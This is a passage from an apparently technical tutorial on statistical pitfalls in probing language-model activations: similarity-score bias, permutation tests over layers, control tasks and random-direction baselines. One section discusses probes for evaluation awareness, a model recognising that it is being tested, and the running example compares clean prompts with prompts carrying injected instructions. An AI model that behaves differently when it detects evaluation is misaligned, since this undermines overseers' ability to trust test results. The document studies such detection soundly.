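The effective number of dimensions from the previous section, also known as the participation ratio and written $k_{\text{eff}}$ here, is biased as well, but downwards. Noise makes some estimated variances too large and others too small, which inflates the sum of squared variances in the denominator of its formula. For roughly normal data, an estimate from n prompts is about

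$$\frac{1}{1/k_{\text{eff}} + 1/(n-1)}.$$

| True effective dimensions | Estimate from 100 prompts | Estimate from 50 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 97 | 48 |
| 500 | 83 | 45 |
| 50 | 33 | 25 |

If two classes both have 50 effective dimensions, the estimates from 180 clean and 20 poisoned prompts would be about 39 and 14. An analyst could easily mistake this difference for evidence that injected instructions compress the model's activations. The number of principal components needed to explain 90% of the variance also depends on sample size, since 20 points can vary in at most 19 directions around their mean.

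Using the same number of prompts per class again makes the comparison fairer, though it can shrink a real difference. In the table, classes with 500 and 4,096 effective dimensions both come out below 100. A better estimate comes from combining only different prompts. For four different prompts from one class, take the differences $u = x_1 - x_2$ and $v = x_3 - x_4$. Then

$$k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{E\left[\|u\|^2\,\|v\|^2\right]}{E\left[(u\cdot v)^2\right]}.$$

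Averaging the numerator and the denominator over many sets of four prompts gives an unbiased estimate of each. Their ratio is still slightly biased, but much less biased than the usual estimate.

Fay and colleagues' local dispersion ratio needs equal sample sizes for another reason. The 30 nearest neighbours of a point are 3% of a set of 1,000 but 6% of a set of 500, so in the smaller set they lie farther from the point and describe a different part of the cloud.

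### Two unrelated models can look 95% similar

Similarity scores compare two models on the same inputs, such as our 200 prompts. A popular one is centred kernel alignment, or CKA, which measures whether prompts that are close together in one model are also close together in the other. For each model, subtract the mean activation and make a 200 × 200 table of the inner products between all pairs of prompts. If the tables are K and L, then

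$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} K_{ij}L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} K_{ij}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} L_{ij}^2}}.$$

CKA is 1 if one set of activations is a rotated and rescaled copy of the other. If the two models' activations were independent noise in 4,096 coordinates, CKA would be about 0.95 rather than near zero.

Most of the score comes from the diagonals of the two tables, where each prompt is compared with itself. A diagonal entry is the inner product of an activation with itself, which is about 4,096, while a typical off-diagonal entry is about 64 in size and equally likely to be positive or negative. Both tables therefore have large positive numbers in the same 200 places.

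Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, derive the effect from covariances. The top of the CKA formula is proportional to the sum of the squared covariances between every coordinate of one model and every coordinate of the other. With n inputs and independent coordinates of variance 1, each squared covariance averages 1/(n − 1), so a pair of models with $d_x$ and $d_y$ coordinates has a total of

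$$\frac{d_x d_y}{n-1}.$$

After the division in the CKA formula, the chance level is about d/n when d is much smaller than n, and it levels off below 1 as d grows. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact formula for any dataset. If we randomly re-pair the inputs of the two models, average CKA is the geometric mean of the two estimated participation ratios, divided by n − 1. For 200 prompts, this average is 0.95 for independent noise in 4,096 coordinates but only about 0.2 if both models have 50 effective dimensions. The bias therefore depends on how the activations vary as well as on the width of the model.

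Width also inflates CKA when the models share something. Gröger and colleagues consider two models whose true CKA is $\rho^2$, for example 0.25. If the number of inputs stays fixed while the number of coordinates grows, the measured CKA approaches 1 regardless of the true value.

### Debiased CKA

Since the diagonal causes the bias, debiased CKA leaves it out. Let $\tilde{K}$ and $\tilde{L}$ be the tables of inner products before centring, with zeros on the diagonal, and let $\tilde{K}_{i\cdot}$ and $\tilde{L}_{i\cdot}$ be the sums of their rows. Song and colleagues published the following estimator in 2012:

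$$H(K,L) = \frac{1}{n(n-3)}\left[\sum_{i,j}\tilde{K}_{ij}\tilde{L}_{ij} + \frac{\sum_{i,j}\tilde{K}_{ij}\,\sum_{i,j}\tilde{L}_{ij}}{(n-1)(n-2)} - \frac{2}{n-2}\sum_i \tilde{K}_{i\cdot}\tilde{L}_{i\cdot}\right].$$

The last two terms replace the usual centring, which would mix the diagonal back into the other entries. Debiased CKA is $H(K,L)/\sqrt{H(K,K)\,H(L,L)}$. Like cross-validated distances, it uses only products of different data points and can be slightly negative.

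Shi and colleagues prove that the average debiased CKA over random pairings of $n$ prompts is exactly zero, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2/(n(n-3))}$. This is about 0.007 for 200 prompts, so a debiased CKA of 0.05 would be far above chance, whereas an ordinary CKA of 0.95 might not be.

### Neighbour overlap has a much lower chance level

Neighbour overlap, also called mutual k-nearest-neighbour alignment, is another way to compare models. It is the share of an input's k nearest neighbours in one model that are also among its k nearest neighbours in the other, averaged over all inputs.

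If the models are unrelated, each of the k neighbours in the first model has a chance of k/(n − 1) of being among the k neighbours in the second, so the expected overlap is also k/(n − 1). With k = 10, this is about 5% for 200 prompts and 1% for 1,024. The formula does not include the number of coordinates, so a wider model does not have a higher expected overlap by chance.

### The best pair of layers

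Researchers often do not know which layers of two models correspond, so they compare every layer of one with every layer of the other and report the highest score. This adds a second bias that grows with the number of layers. If the chance scores were independent and normally distributed, the highest of four scores would average about one standard deviation above the mean, and the highest of 16,384 would average about four standard deviations above it. Scores from neighbouring layers are correlated, so the real increase is smaller.

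Gröger and colleagues demonstrated the effect with pairs of artificial models whose activations were pure noise. The highest CKA across pairs of layers was larger for models with 128 layers than for models with two. The increase remained when they corrected each pair of layers separately and then took the maximum, but not when they corrected the maximum itself (see "How should chance be measured for a trained probe or a searched-for result?").

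### A calibrated similarity score

To correct for width and depth together, Gröger and colleagues shuffle which input in one model is paired with which input in the other. When the reported score is a maximum over layers, they apply the same shuffle to every layer and take the maximum again. They pool the real score s with the shuffled scores and find the threshold c that separates roughly the top 5%. With 200 shuffles, c is the 191st smallest of the 201 scores. The calibrated score is

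$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s-c}{s_{\max}-c},\,0\right),$$

where $s_{\max}$ is the highest possible score, usually 1. If the threshold is 0.90 and the real score is 0.92, the calibrated score is 0.02/0.10 = 0.2. The shuffles also provide an ordinary permutation p-value.

They tested this on independent noise with 128 to 4,096 samples and 128 to 2,048 coordinates. Raw scores rose with the ratio of coordinates to samples, but calibrated scores stayed at zero, with a false positive rate of at most 5%. Results were similar for normal and heavy-tailed noise, and calibrated CKA closely matched debiased CKA. In real vision models given the same 1,024 images, the threshold rose with the combined width of the two models (correlation 0.88). The threshold was stable after about 50 shuffles, but they recommend at least 200.

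### Are AI models converging on one representation?

These biases affect the well-known claim in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) that as vision and language models grow, they measure the distance between data points more and more alike. The paper suggests that the models are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. But larger models also tend to be wider and deeper, so some similarity scores would rise with size even if the models had nothing in common.

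Gröger and colleagues repeated the comparison with 1,024 images and captions from Wikipedia, 12 language models and 17 vision models. This made 204 pairs of models, with between 0.19 and 8 coordinates per sample. For each measure, they calculated how strongly the highest score over layers correlated with the language model's capability, before and after calibration:

| Measure | Correlation before | Correlation after |
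|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Debiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes similarity (how well one set of points fits the other after rotation) | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Neighbour overlap, k = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Neighbour overlap, k = 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

After calibration, the measures of overall geometry lost much of their trend towards greater similarity between more capable models, while neighbour overlap kept it. All 204 pairs of models were still significantly more similar than chance by both types of measure.

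The similarity between models held for neighbours but not for exact distances. When Gröger and colleagues used a version of CKA that counts only very close points and depends on how close they are, calibrated scores fell to about zero. They therefore proposed an "Aristotelian" hypothesis, in which models converge on which data points are near each other. Convergence in the full Platonic sense would imply this weaker kind. A smaller test with video and text gave the same pattern.

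### Local or global, neighbours or distances?

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, September 2026), a follow-up, argues that this comparison changed two things at once. Neighbour overlap is local and ignores exact distances, whereas CKA is global and depends on them. To separate the two, the paper adds a global measure that ignores exact distances. It uses the minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects all the data points without loops. For 1,024 points, each tree has 1,023 links, and the score is the share of links that two models' trees have in common.

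After calibration, tree overlap generally rose with model size, as neighbour overlap did. Across the 204 pairs of models, the two measures had a rank correlation of 0.968. You et al. then gave a shared link less weight if its length differed between the models. With a mild penalty, local scores kept 86% of their original value and global scores 83%. With a penalty 100 times stricter, both kept about 6%. The trend with model size also flattened, which is more informative than the drop in scores because a stricter penalty has to lower them. They conclude that models converge on relations between data points at both scales, but much less on distances.

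The evidence for the global part is weaker than the correlation suggests. Shi and colleagues point out that a minimum spanning tree always contains the link from each point to its nearest neighbour. In their data, these links made up about 88% of the links that two models shared, so tree overlap mostly measures the same thing as neighbour overlap with k = 1. The remaining shared links were more common than chance in nearly all pairs of models, but did not clearly increase with model size.

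What counts as "local" also depends on the size of the dataset. Ten neighbours among 1,024 images are the nearest 1%, which may include any picture of roughly the same kind of thing. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) searched for neighbours in a larger set of 15 million items. The overlap between a vision model and a language model at k = 10 fell from 0.135 to 0.008. This is still far above the chance level of less than one in a million, but the models rarely agreed on the very closest items. When k was kept at 1% of the dataset, the overlap remained stable. The paper concludes that the models share broad categories but organize the details within them differently. On this view, even the neighbour overlap that survived calibration is evidence of coarse similarity.

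### Can calibration remove a real trend?

In October 2026, Shi and colleagues questioned whether calibration had removed only bias. Chance levels for CKA differ between layers, and the threshold for a maximum over layers is close to the highest of these levels. The best-matching layers may have a much lower chance level.

Suppose the best pair of layers in a small model has a CKA of 0.50, and the highest chance level in any pair is 0.45. The calibrated score is 0.05/0.55 = 0.09. In a larger model, the best pair reaches 0.55, but one very high-dimensional layer raises the highest chance level to 0.53, so the calibrated score is 0.02/0.47 = 0.04. The score falls even if the chance level for the best-matching layers is 0.10 in both models. The calibrated maximum is still a valid test of whether two models have anything in common, but it can be a poor guide to which pair of models has more in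 common.

In four families of language models, the threshold followed the highest chance level. Shi and colleagues measured each trend as the average rank correlation between CKA and model size. Calibration lowered this correlation from 0.89 to −0.02 for BLOOMZ, from 0.88 to 0.18 for OpenLLaMA and from 0.68 to −0.85 for LLaMA-1, but only from 0.93 to 0.89 for Pythia. When they instead compared fixed layers, in the middle or at the end of each model, the trend in calibrated CKA kept its direction in all four families. They therefore consider global convergence an open question.

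They had only three sizes of LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA, too few for any trend to be statistically significant. Their explanation is also incomplete, because calibrating each pair of layers before taking the maximum still reversed the LLaMA-1 trend, contrary to their prediction. The original method clips extreme activation values before rescaling each activation to length 1. Without the clipping, the BLOOMZ trends at middle layers reversed for both CKA and neighbour overlap.

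The two studies also disagree about debiased CKA. Gröger and colleagues found that calibration removed its trend entirely, from 0.65 to −0.01, while Shi and colleagues found that calibration changed the trend by at most 0.06 in any family. The first study measured the trend across all pairs of models and the second within families, which may explain some of the disagreement. The drop in the first study is still surprising, because debiased CKA has a chance level of zero at every layer, so calibration should have little bias to remove. Comparing debiased CKA at layers chosen in advance would avoid both the width bias and the search over layers.

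The closest thing to a reply from the original authors appears to be *Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone* (Schnaus, Dagès and colleagues, 2026), also from October. Phillip Isola co-wrote both this paper and the 2024 one. Schnaus and colleagues acknowledge that the extent of convergence is unclear, citing both Gröger and Koepke, and test shared geometry in a different way. Their method takes a set of images and a set of captions, with no information about which belong together. It groups each set into clusters, matches the clusters by maximizing CKA, and then refines the match by rotating one set onto the other.

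The score is the share of candidates that ended up closer to an item than its true match did. It is 0.5 for random matching and 0 for perfect matching, regardless of the number of coordinates or samples. The average over 21 pairs of vision and language models was 0.154. CLIP, which was trained on 400 million matched images and captions, scored 0.0006. The method would not have worked if the models' geometries had been unrelated, so the result is good evidence that they share a coarse structure, but it does not show that the similarity increases as models grow.

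## How should chance be measured for a trained probe or a searched-for result?

To measure chance for a trained probe, an analyst should shuffle the labels and then repeat every step that used them: fitting the probe, tuning its settings, and choosing the layer and the statistic. DiProPerm follows this rule for the fitting step by refitting its direction after each shuffle. An analyst who also picked the best of 32 layers has to search all 32 again after every shuffle.

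A permutation test's guaranteed false positive rate depends on scoring every labelling with the same procedure. If the analyst tuned the procedure to the real labels, the real labelling has an advantage over the shuffled ones and can score in the top 5% far more than 5% of the time, even when there is no real effect.

Steps that don't use the labels need not be repeated each time the labels are shuffled. In *Same Evidence, Different Target* (2026), researchers trained a classifier on a language model's internal states to recognize how a piece of evidence bears on a causal question, and they refitted it in each of 1,000 shuffles. In the tests with a fixed penalty on large weights, they kept the same rescaling of the coordinates throughout, because rescaling does not use labels. In another test, they had used labelled data to choose the penalty, so they repeated the whole selection in every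 shuffle.

*Beyond pass or fail* (2026), a study of the Turing test, also refits its models on shuffled labels, but uses the same penalty each time. Reusing the penalty is fair only if its value did not depend on the labels under test.

Some searches cannot be repeated on shuffled labels. If an analyst looked at a dozen plots before deciding what to measure, for example, no program can reproduce that decision, so the analyst has to test the finding on new prompts.

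### What a search over layers costs

Searching 32 independent layers at the 0.05 cut-off produces the 81% false alarm rate from the first section. Suppose a probe guesses on 60 held-out prompts. At a layer chosen in advance, it needs 37 correct answers (62%) to pass. The best of 32 independent layers needs 42 (70%), and it will get about 63% right on average by guessing.

*Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) shows on real activations how choosing the best layer raises the AUROC expected by chance. The researchers trained probes to predict whether a model's answers to medical questions were correct, then shuffled the training labels and retrained. With shuffled labels, the AUROC averaged 0.488 over all layers, but at the best layer it ranged from 0.497 to 0.622 across 16 combinations of model and writing style. Shuffled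 labels can therefore produce a best-layer AUROC of 0.60, which would look well above chance if compared with the average of 0.488. With the real labels, the AUROC was between 0.71 and 0.77, which is too high for the layer search to explain.

The choice of a best layer can also be arbitrary. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, points out that a probe may reach its maximum accuracy at several layers. The software's tie-breaking rule then determines which layer counts as best, and the analyst's later measurements at that layer depend partly on the rule.

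### The maximum-statistic correction

To correct for a search over layers, the analyst compares the best real result with the best result from each shuffle. In the running example:

1. Compute the statistic at all 32 layers with the real labels and keep the largest value, $M_0$.
2. Shuffle the 200 labels once and use the same shuffled labels at every layer.
3. Recompute the statistic at all 32 layers, including any training and tuning, and keep the largest value.
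4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 to get $M_1, \dots, M_B$.
5. If b of these values are at least as large as $M_0$, the p-value is $(1 + b)/(1 + B)$.

Applying each shuffle to all layers preserves the correlations between them, so the correction is no stricter than necessary. If all 32 layers contained identical activations, each shuffle would give 32 equal values, and taking the largest would leave the cut-off unchanged. If the layers were independent and their statistics followed a standard normal distribution, the cut-off would rise from 1.64 to 2.95. Real layers fall between these two cases. The Bonferroni correction ignores the correlations and lowers the p-value threshold for each layer to 0.05/32 ≈ 0.0016. No layer can reach that threshold with fewer than 639 shuffles, whereas the maximum statistic can reach p = 0.05 with 19.

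The same shuffles can identify which layers differ. The analyst reports each layer whose real statistic exceeds 95% of the maxima from the shuffles. This keeps the chance of one or more false alarms among the 32 layers to at most 5%.

Taking the maximum across layers works poorly if the statistic has a different scale at each layer. Distances between means grow with the size of the activations, so the layer with the largest activations could produce the maximum in every shuffle and hide a real difference in another layer. To prevent this, the analyst can pool each layer's real and shuffled values, subtract their average and divide by their standard deviation before taking the maximum. The same rescaling allows a search over different statistics, such as a distance and a probe's accuracy, or over settings such as the neighbourhood size k in the local dispersion ratio. Gröger and colleagues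 used this correction to calibrate their similarity scores.

Retraining can be slow. With 32 layers, 999 shuffles and five-fold cross-validation, the analyst has to fit about 160,000 probes. Braun (2026), in *Excess Separability*, avoids this by using ridge regression, which fits labels coded as +1 and −1 with a penalty on large weights. Its predictions are

$$\hat{u} = \Pi y,$$

where y is the list of labels and the matrix $\Pi$ depends only on the activations, the penalty and the division into folds. The analyst computes $\Pi$ once per layer, and multiplying it by shuffled labels gives exactly the predictions of a retrained probe. With 1,000 items per class and 2,048 coordinates, building the matrix took 6.5 seconds and 2,000 shuffles took another 2.4 seconds. Braun estimates that ordinary refitting would have taken 1.9 hours.

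The shortcut works only if the penalty does not depend on the labels. Braun chooses the penalty on an inner part of the training data. If that choice uses the real labels, a strict test would build one matrix for each candidate penalty and choose the penalty again for every shuffle of the labels.

### Control tasks and selectivity

A probe trained on shuffled labels has nothing to learn that would help on held-out data. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) instead studied how much of a probe's accuracy could come from memorizing a label for each word. Their probes predicted parts of speech and grammatical links between words.

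One control task for probes gives each distinct word a random label and keeps it wherever the word occurs. For example, "dog" might be labeled a preposition in every sentence. A probe can label new sentences correctly only by recognizing each word and remembering its label, but this can be enough to raise its held-out accuracy far above chance. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

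Hewitt and Liang tested probes on ELMo, an early language model, and found that popular probes were not selective. Probes on its first layer were slightly more accurate at tagging parts of speech than probes on its second, but the second-layer probes were much more selective. They suggest that probes partly use word identity to predict parts of speech, and that word identity is harder to read from the second layer. Probes on an untrained network were about as accurate as those on the second layer but far less selective, so accuracy alone might have suggested that the second layer had learned nothing about parts of speech.

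*Probing via Prompting* (2022) challenges the use of control tasks with a probe that prompts a language model for the label. The probe scored about 94% on real parts of speech and 74.48% on the control task, a gap of only 19.80 percentage points. By this measure it was the least selective probe in the study, but the researchers' other experiments indicated the opposite. They attribute the contradiction to the assumption that a model's activations cannot encode random labels, so all the control accuracy must come from the probe. But activations do encode which word the model is reading, and a probe needs little more than that to look up a random label.

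In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) measured selectivity for 12 concepts at 19 points in the training of two models from Pythia, a family of open research models. For two of the concepts, the length of a word's grammatical link and its depth in the sentence structure, selectivity was negative at every point in both models. Word identity was easier to read from the activations than the true labels, which depend more on context. Selectivity for both concepts rose steadily during training, and the negative values do not mean that the models lacked them.

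Selectivity can also be too high. In five of the tasks, Wang and colleagues trained probes to predict the frequencies of words, word pairs or word triples, and scored them by R², the share of the variance that a probe explains. None of the test items appeared in the training data, so a probe trained on random labels could not have memorized the labels of the test items. It did worse than guessing the average, which makes R² negative. Subtracting this negative control score pushed selectivity above the real score, and for some tasks above 1. Wang and colleagues mainly needed to know when selectivity rose fastest, which a constant offset does not affect. Using raw scores instead changed their conclusion about the order of events for only 2 of 24 combinations of model and task. Studies that treat selectivity as an amount of knowledge should report both scores as well as their difference.

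A baseline that uses only the suspected shortcut is often easier to interpret. In the same study, a probe predicted whether the next verb would be singular or plural. Always guessing the more common answer gave 66.9% accuracy, predicting from only the last word before the verb gave 84.7%, and the probe reached 93%. About two thirds of the probe's advantage over guessing was therefore available from that one word.

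Each prompt in the running example appears only once, so memorizing random labels for individual prompts would not help the probe with new prompts, and the control task would reduce to a label shuffle. A useful control task needs to assign random labels to something that prompts share. If many prompts contained the same few user questions, the analyst could give each question a random label and test how well the probe learned those labels.

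### Refitted shuffles, bootstraps and random directions

Researchers use three common baselines for probes, and each answers a different question:

| Baseline | What changes each time | What stays fixed | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels with refitting | The labels and the probe | The activations | How well would this procedure do if the classes did not differ? |
| Bootstrap with a fixed probe | Which test prompts count, and how often | The probe and the labels | How precisely do these prompts measure this probe's accuracy? |
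| Random directions | The direction | The activations and the labels | Would a direction chosen blindly do as well? |

A bootstrap with a fixed probe is reasonable for a single held-out set. If the classes do not differ, any probe trained on separate data is right half the time on average, and the only remaining noise comes from the test prompts. In cross-validation, however, each prompt helps train the probes that score other prompts, so the scores are not independent. Resampling them with the probes held fixed also misses the variation from training.

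Random directions are an incomplete control. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, used them to check probes for evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it. At every layer of six models, they computed a direction by averaging the activation differences within 16 pairs of prompts. The prompts in each pair differed only in wording such as "You are talking to a real user" or "You are talking to an AI evaluator". They then tested how well these directions separated 100 real user prompts from 100 prompts in MASK, a test of honesty. The AUROC was above 0.7 at the best layer of every model, while random directions stayed near 0.5 at all layers. Heidari and colleagues conclude that the separation is specific to the direction from the contrastive pairs.

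The gap is too large to be explained by sampling noise. With 100 prompts per set, the AUROC of an uninformative direction has a standard deviation of about 0.04, so the best of 64 independent layers would average only about 0.60. But comparing the probes with random directions adds little evidence about what the probes respond to.

Heidari and colleagues drew isotropic directions, which are equally likely to point any way in activation space. Reversing a direction turns an AUROC of 0.8 into 0.2, and both directions are equally likely to be drawn, so the average AUROC is 0.5 however much the two sets of prompts differ. Only the spread of the results is informative, and it will usually be small. In 4,096 dimensions, the cosine between a random direction and any fixed direction is typically about 1/64. If two classes were 5 standard deviations apart along one direction and all coordinates had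 independent noise, that direction would have an AUROC above 0.999, while a typical random direction would have one within about 0.02 of 0.5.

A direction fitted to prompt length, topic or formatting would therefore beat isotropic directions just as easily as one fitted to evaluation awareness. Heidari and colleagues acknowledge that the test prompts differ in topic, style and length, but argue that the contrastive pairs do not, so the direction probably does not depend mainly on these features. The direction may still be slightly sensitive to topic, which could be enough to separate two very different sets of prompts. A result from Nemotron, one of the six models, suggests this. When they averaged over all tokens, the AUROC in the middle layers was about 0.3, so the direction separated the two sets but ranked them in the wrong order (see "What can a label shuffle not rule out?").

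Random directions were more useful in the study's other analysis, because they went through the same search over layers as the probe. Heidari and colleagues measured how well each prompt's probe score predicted whether the model would mention being tested. The probe's strongest correlation at any layer was 0.188 for Qwen3-32B and 0.159 for Olmo3-7B, compared with 0.134 and 0.124 for the best of ten random draws. In the other four models, the probe did worse than the best random draw. Without this baseline, a correlation of 0.12 might have looked like a weak but real link. Even the two higher results are not strong evidence, since beating all ten random draws corresponds to a p-value of 1/11 ≈ 0.09.

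### Fairer random directions

A better random direction shares more properties with the fitted one. *SteerCheck* (2026) compares three kinds. Isotropic directions match the fitted direction only in length. Other directions are random but lie within the eight dimensions in which the activations vary most, so they have a much better chance of meeting any large difference between prompts. The third kind comes from the contrastive pairs themselves:

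$$v = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \epsilon_i d_i,$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between the two activations in pair i, and a coin toss makes $\epsilon_i$ either +1 or −1. This amounts to shuffling the two labels within each pair and refitting the direction. With 16 pairs there are 65,536 ways to assign the signs.

*SteerCheck* warns that these sign-randomized directions can still resemble the real one. Suppose each difference is a shared part of length 1 plus independent noise of length 1. The average of 16 real differences has a cosine of 0.97 with the shared part. Randomizing the signs typically shrinks the shared part to a quarter of its length, but the averaged noise is just as small, so the cosine is still about 0.7, positive or negative. Adding pairs does not reduce this resemblance, because both parts shrink at the same rate. Many sign-randomized directions would therefore separate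 the classes fairly well, and a test based on AUROC would have little power. The length of the average difference is a better statistic, since randomizing the signs reduces it from about 1.03 to about 0.35.

The same issues arise when researchers change activations to see how a model's behaviour responds. In most of Jiang's experiments, the probe's direction carried tens of times as much variance as a random one. Deleting a random direction would disturb the model less for that reason alone, so Jiang also deleted random directions whose variance was within 20% of the probe direction's. When Jiang deleted many directions at once, the control was to delete the same number of random directions. Deleting the directions from which a probe could read the task reduced two pretrained models' relative accuracy by 71% and 89%, while deleting the random sets reduced it by less than 3%.

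*How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) adds fitted directions to activations to steer a model towards a behaviour. The fitted directions had an average effect of 0.124 on held-out data. The average was close to zero for three kinds of control: random directions of the same length, directions fitted to shuffled labels, and directions that disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated prompts as much as the fitted directions did. If reversing a direction roughly reverses its effect, symmetry would bring the control averages close to zero anyway, so the effects of individual control directions are more informative. The researchers drew only 20 directions per control, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/21 ≈ 0.048, and they treat the comparison as descriptive.

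### Braun's test for contaminated benchmarks

Braun's paper, a single-author preprint from August 2026, follows a refitted permutation test from simulation to real models. The test looks for benchmark contamination, which means that a model saw the questions of a test during its training. A probe tries to separate suspect items, taken from the benchmark, from reference items that the model has probably not seen. The two sets may also differ in style or topic, so Braun trains a second classifier on surface features, such as character sequences and word lengths, without using the model under test. Excess separability at layer $\ell$ is

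$$\Delta_\ell = \text{BA}_\ell - \text{BA}_{\text{surface}},$$

where BA is balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the two classes.

A test based on the largest $\Delta_\ell$ over all layers can give too many false positives, even when the maximum is recomputed in every shuffle. Braun ran this test on simulated activations in which the two sets differed on the surface but there was no contamination. It gave a false positive in 3% of simulated studies with 96 surface features and in 98.8% with 1,200. A classifier with more features has more weights to estimate from the same items, so the surface classifier's accuracy fell from 65% to 57% and the probe looked better by comparison. Recomputing the maximum could not correct this, because shuffling removes the surface difference that caused the problem.

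Braun therefore replaced raw accuracy with a contrast between layers, $\sum_\ell w_\ell \text{BA}_\ell$, whose weights sum to zero. For example, if three layers have weights of −1, 0 and 1 and accuracies of 60%, 64% and 66%, the contrast is 6 points. Subtracting the same surface accuracy from every layer leaves the contrast unchanged, so the number of surface features no longer affects it.

The contrast introduces a new assumption, that surface differences are equally easy to read at every depth. When they became easier to read in deeper layers, the false positive rate rose to 71.7%. In a second, more realistic simulation they became harder to read, and the test lost all its power. Braun's solution is to measure the pattern. The analyst divides reference items by a surface property, so that the two groups differ in style but neither is contaminated, and trains probes to separate them. Subtracting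 this baseline gives

$$T = \sum_\ell w_\ell\left(\text{BA}_\ell - \text{BA}_\ell^{\text{baseline}}\right).$$

The simulations gave these false positive rates, against a target of 5%:

| Simpler choice | Rate | Braun's choice | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest excess separability, 1,200 surface features | 98.8% | Contrast across depth | 2.5% |
| Assume a flat baseline, surface signal grows by 50% | 71.7% | Measure the baseline | 5.0% |
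| Baseline from half as many items | 21.7% | Baseline from equally many items | 6.7% |
| Bootstrap with the probe held fixed | 3.0–8.7% | Shuffled labels with refitting | 2.0–2.5% |

The evidence is much stronger for the first two rows than for the others. Braun describes 40 to 60 simulated studies per setting, so the estimate of a true 5% rate has a standard error of about 3 percentage points. The rates for the half-size and full-size baselines correspond to 13 and 4 false positives in 60 studies, and baseline size made no difference in the second simulation. The bootstrap's worst rate is within sampling error of 5%, although theory predicts it will do worse than refitting.

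Braun also requires an internal null, a same-class split of the reference set. The analyst randomly divides the reference items in half, treats one half as suspect, and runs the whole procedure. The reference set is twice the size of the suspect set, so each half is as large as the suspect set. T should be close to zero, and over many splits the p-values should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. Braun suggests checking this with 20 splits and a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures how far a set of values departs from an expected distribution. Twenty splits can reveal only a serious fault. If the true false positive rate were 20%, about four of the 20 p-values would be below 0.05, and the check would usually miss this fault.

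### A baseline with its own noise

Braun then ran the procedure on real models. In two comparisons, articles from before and after a cut-off date differed so much that the surface classifier alone was right 86% of the time, and the procedure gave no verdict. Four comparisons with well-matched texts gave p-values between 0.94 and 1.00.

A stricter trial used models that Oren and colleagues had deliberately contaminated by adding randomly selected questions from a benchmark to the training data. The added and withheld questions therefore differed only by chance. Braun compared models trained on the added questions 7 or 50 times, using probes given either the full record or only the question. One of the four results was significant (p = 0.0075).

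The result looked odd for several reasons. It came from the model with 7 repetitions, although the model with 50 should have shown a stronger effect. For the same model, the probe that used only the question gave a T of the opposite sign. The contrast was also significant only after Braun subtracted the baseline. The result would still have been significant after a correction for four tests, since 4 × 0.0075 = 0.03.

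The cause was the baseline, which Braun estimated from one random split of the reference items and then held fixed in every shuffle. The real T therefore contained noise from the baseline that the shuffled values lacked. When Braun re-estimated the baseline with eight different splits per comparison, its standard deviation across splits was 1.30 to 1.56 times that of the whole null distribution.

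To account for this, Braun added random noise with the baseline's standard deviation to every shuffled value, which raised the p-value from 0.0075 to 0.0745. A rough calculation using a normal distribution confirms the size of this increase. A one-sided p-value of 0.0075 corresponds to a result about 2.43 standard deviations from zero. The baseline's standard deviation was 1.31 times the null's in this comparison, so adding the noise makes the null's standard deviation $\sqrt{1 + 1.31^2} \approx 1.65$ times as large. The result is then only 1.47 standard deviations from zero, which gives p ≈ 0.07.

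The problem had not appeared in the simulations because the surface property used to split the reference items was closely related to the true source of variation. In real text this relation was weaker, so different splits gave very different baselines.

The corrected p-value is uncertain because the baseline's standard deviation is estimated from only eight values, which gives it a relative error of about 27%. Changing it by that much in either direction gives p-values from about 0.04 to 0.10. Braun's correction also assumes that the baseline's noise is independent of the rest of the statistic, although both use some of the same reference items. Braun recommends treating borderline results as unresolved and suggests nested resampling as an improvement.

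The original procedure also broke the rule of repeating every step after each shuffle. The baseline uses only reference items, but Braun selects the split whose accuracy at the embedding layer, before the model has done any processing, is closest to the accuracy for the real suspect and reference sets. That target depends on the real labels, so a strict permutation test would search for a new split after every shuffle.

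## What should be shuffled when data points are not independent?

We have assumed so far that all 200 prompts in the running example are independent, so any prompt can swap labels with any other. When prompts are related, the analyst should shuffle independently sampled units, such as documents, and keep everything within each unit together.

Suppose the 100 clean prompts come from ten documents, with ten prompts from each, and the 100 poisoned prompts come from ten other documents. Each prompt has a score with variance $s^2$, and two scores from the same document have correlation $\rho$. If every document supplies m prompts, the mean of n prompts has variance

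$$\frac{s^2}{n}\left[1 + (m-1)\rho\right].$$

With $\rho$ = 0.3, this variance is 3.7 times the variance for independent prompts. If s = 1, chance differences between the class means have a standard deviation of 0.27. Shuffling individual prompts splits each document's prompts across both groups, so the shuffled differences have a standard deviation of only 0.14, and a two-sided test at the 0.05 cut-off gives a false positive about 31% of the time. Shuffling the labels of whole documents avoids these excess false positives, and there are 184,756 ways to assign the labels.

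Individual labels can be shuffled even when prompts are related, as long as the labels are independent of one another. If a researcher tosses a coin for each prompt to decide whether to poison it, shuffling individual labels mimics that random assignment, even when prompts share documents. Winkler, Webster and colleagues (2015), in *Multi-level block permutation*, found the same pattern in simulated studies of families. Shuffling individuals without regard to family gave the correct 5% false positive rate when relatives resembled each other in only one of the two variables under test. When relatives strongly resembled each other in both, the rate rose to about 10%, while shuffling in ways that preserved the family structure kept it at 5%.

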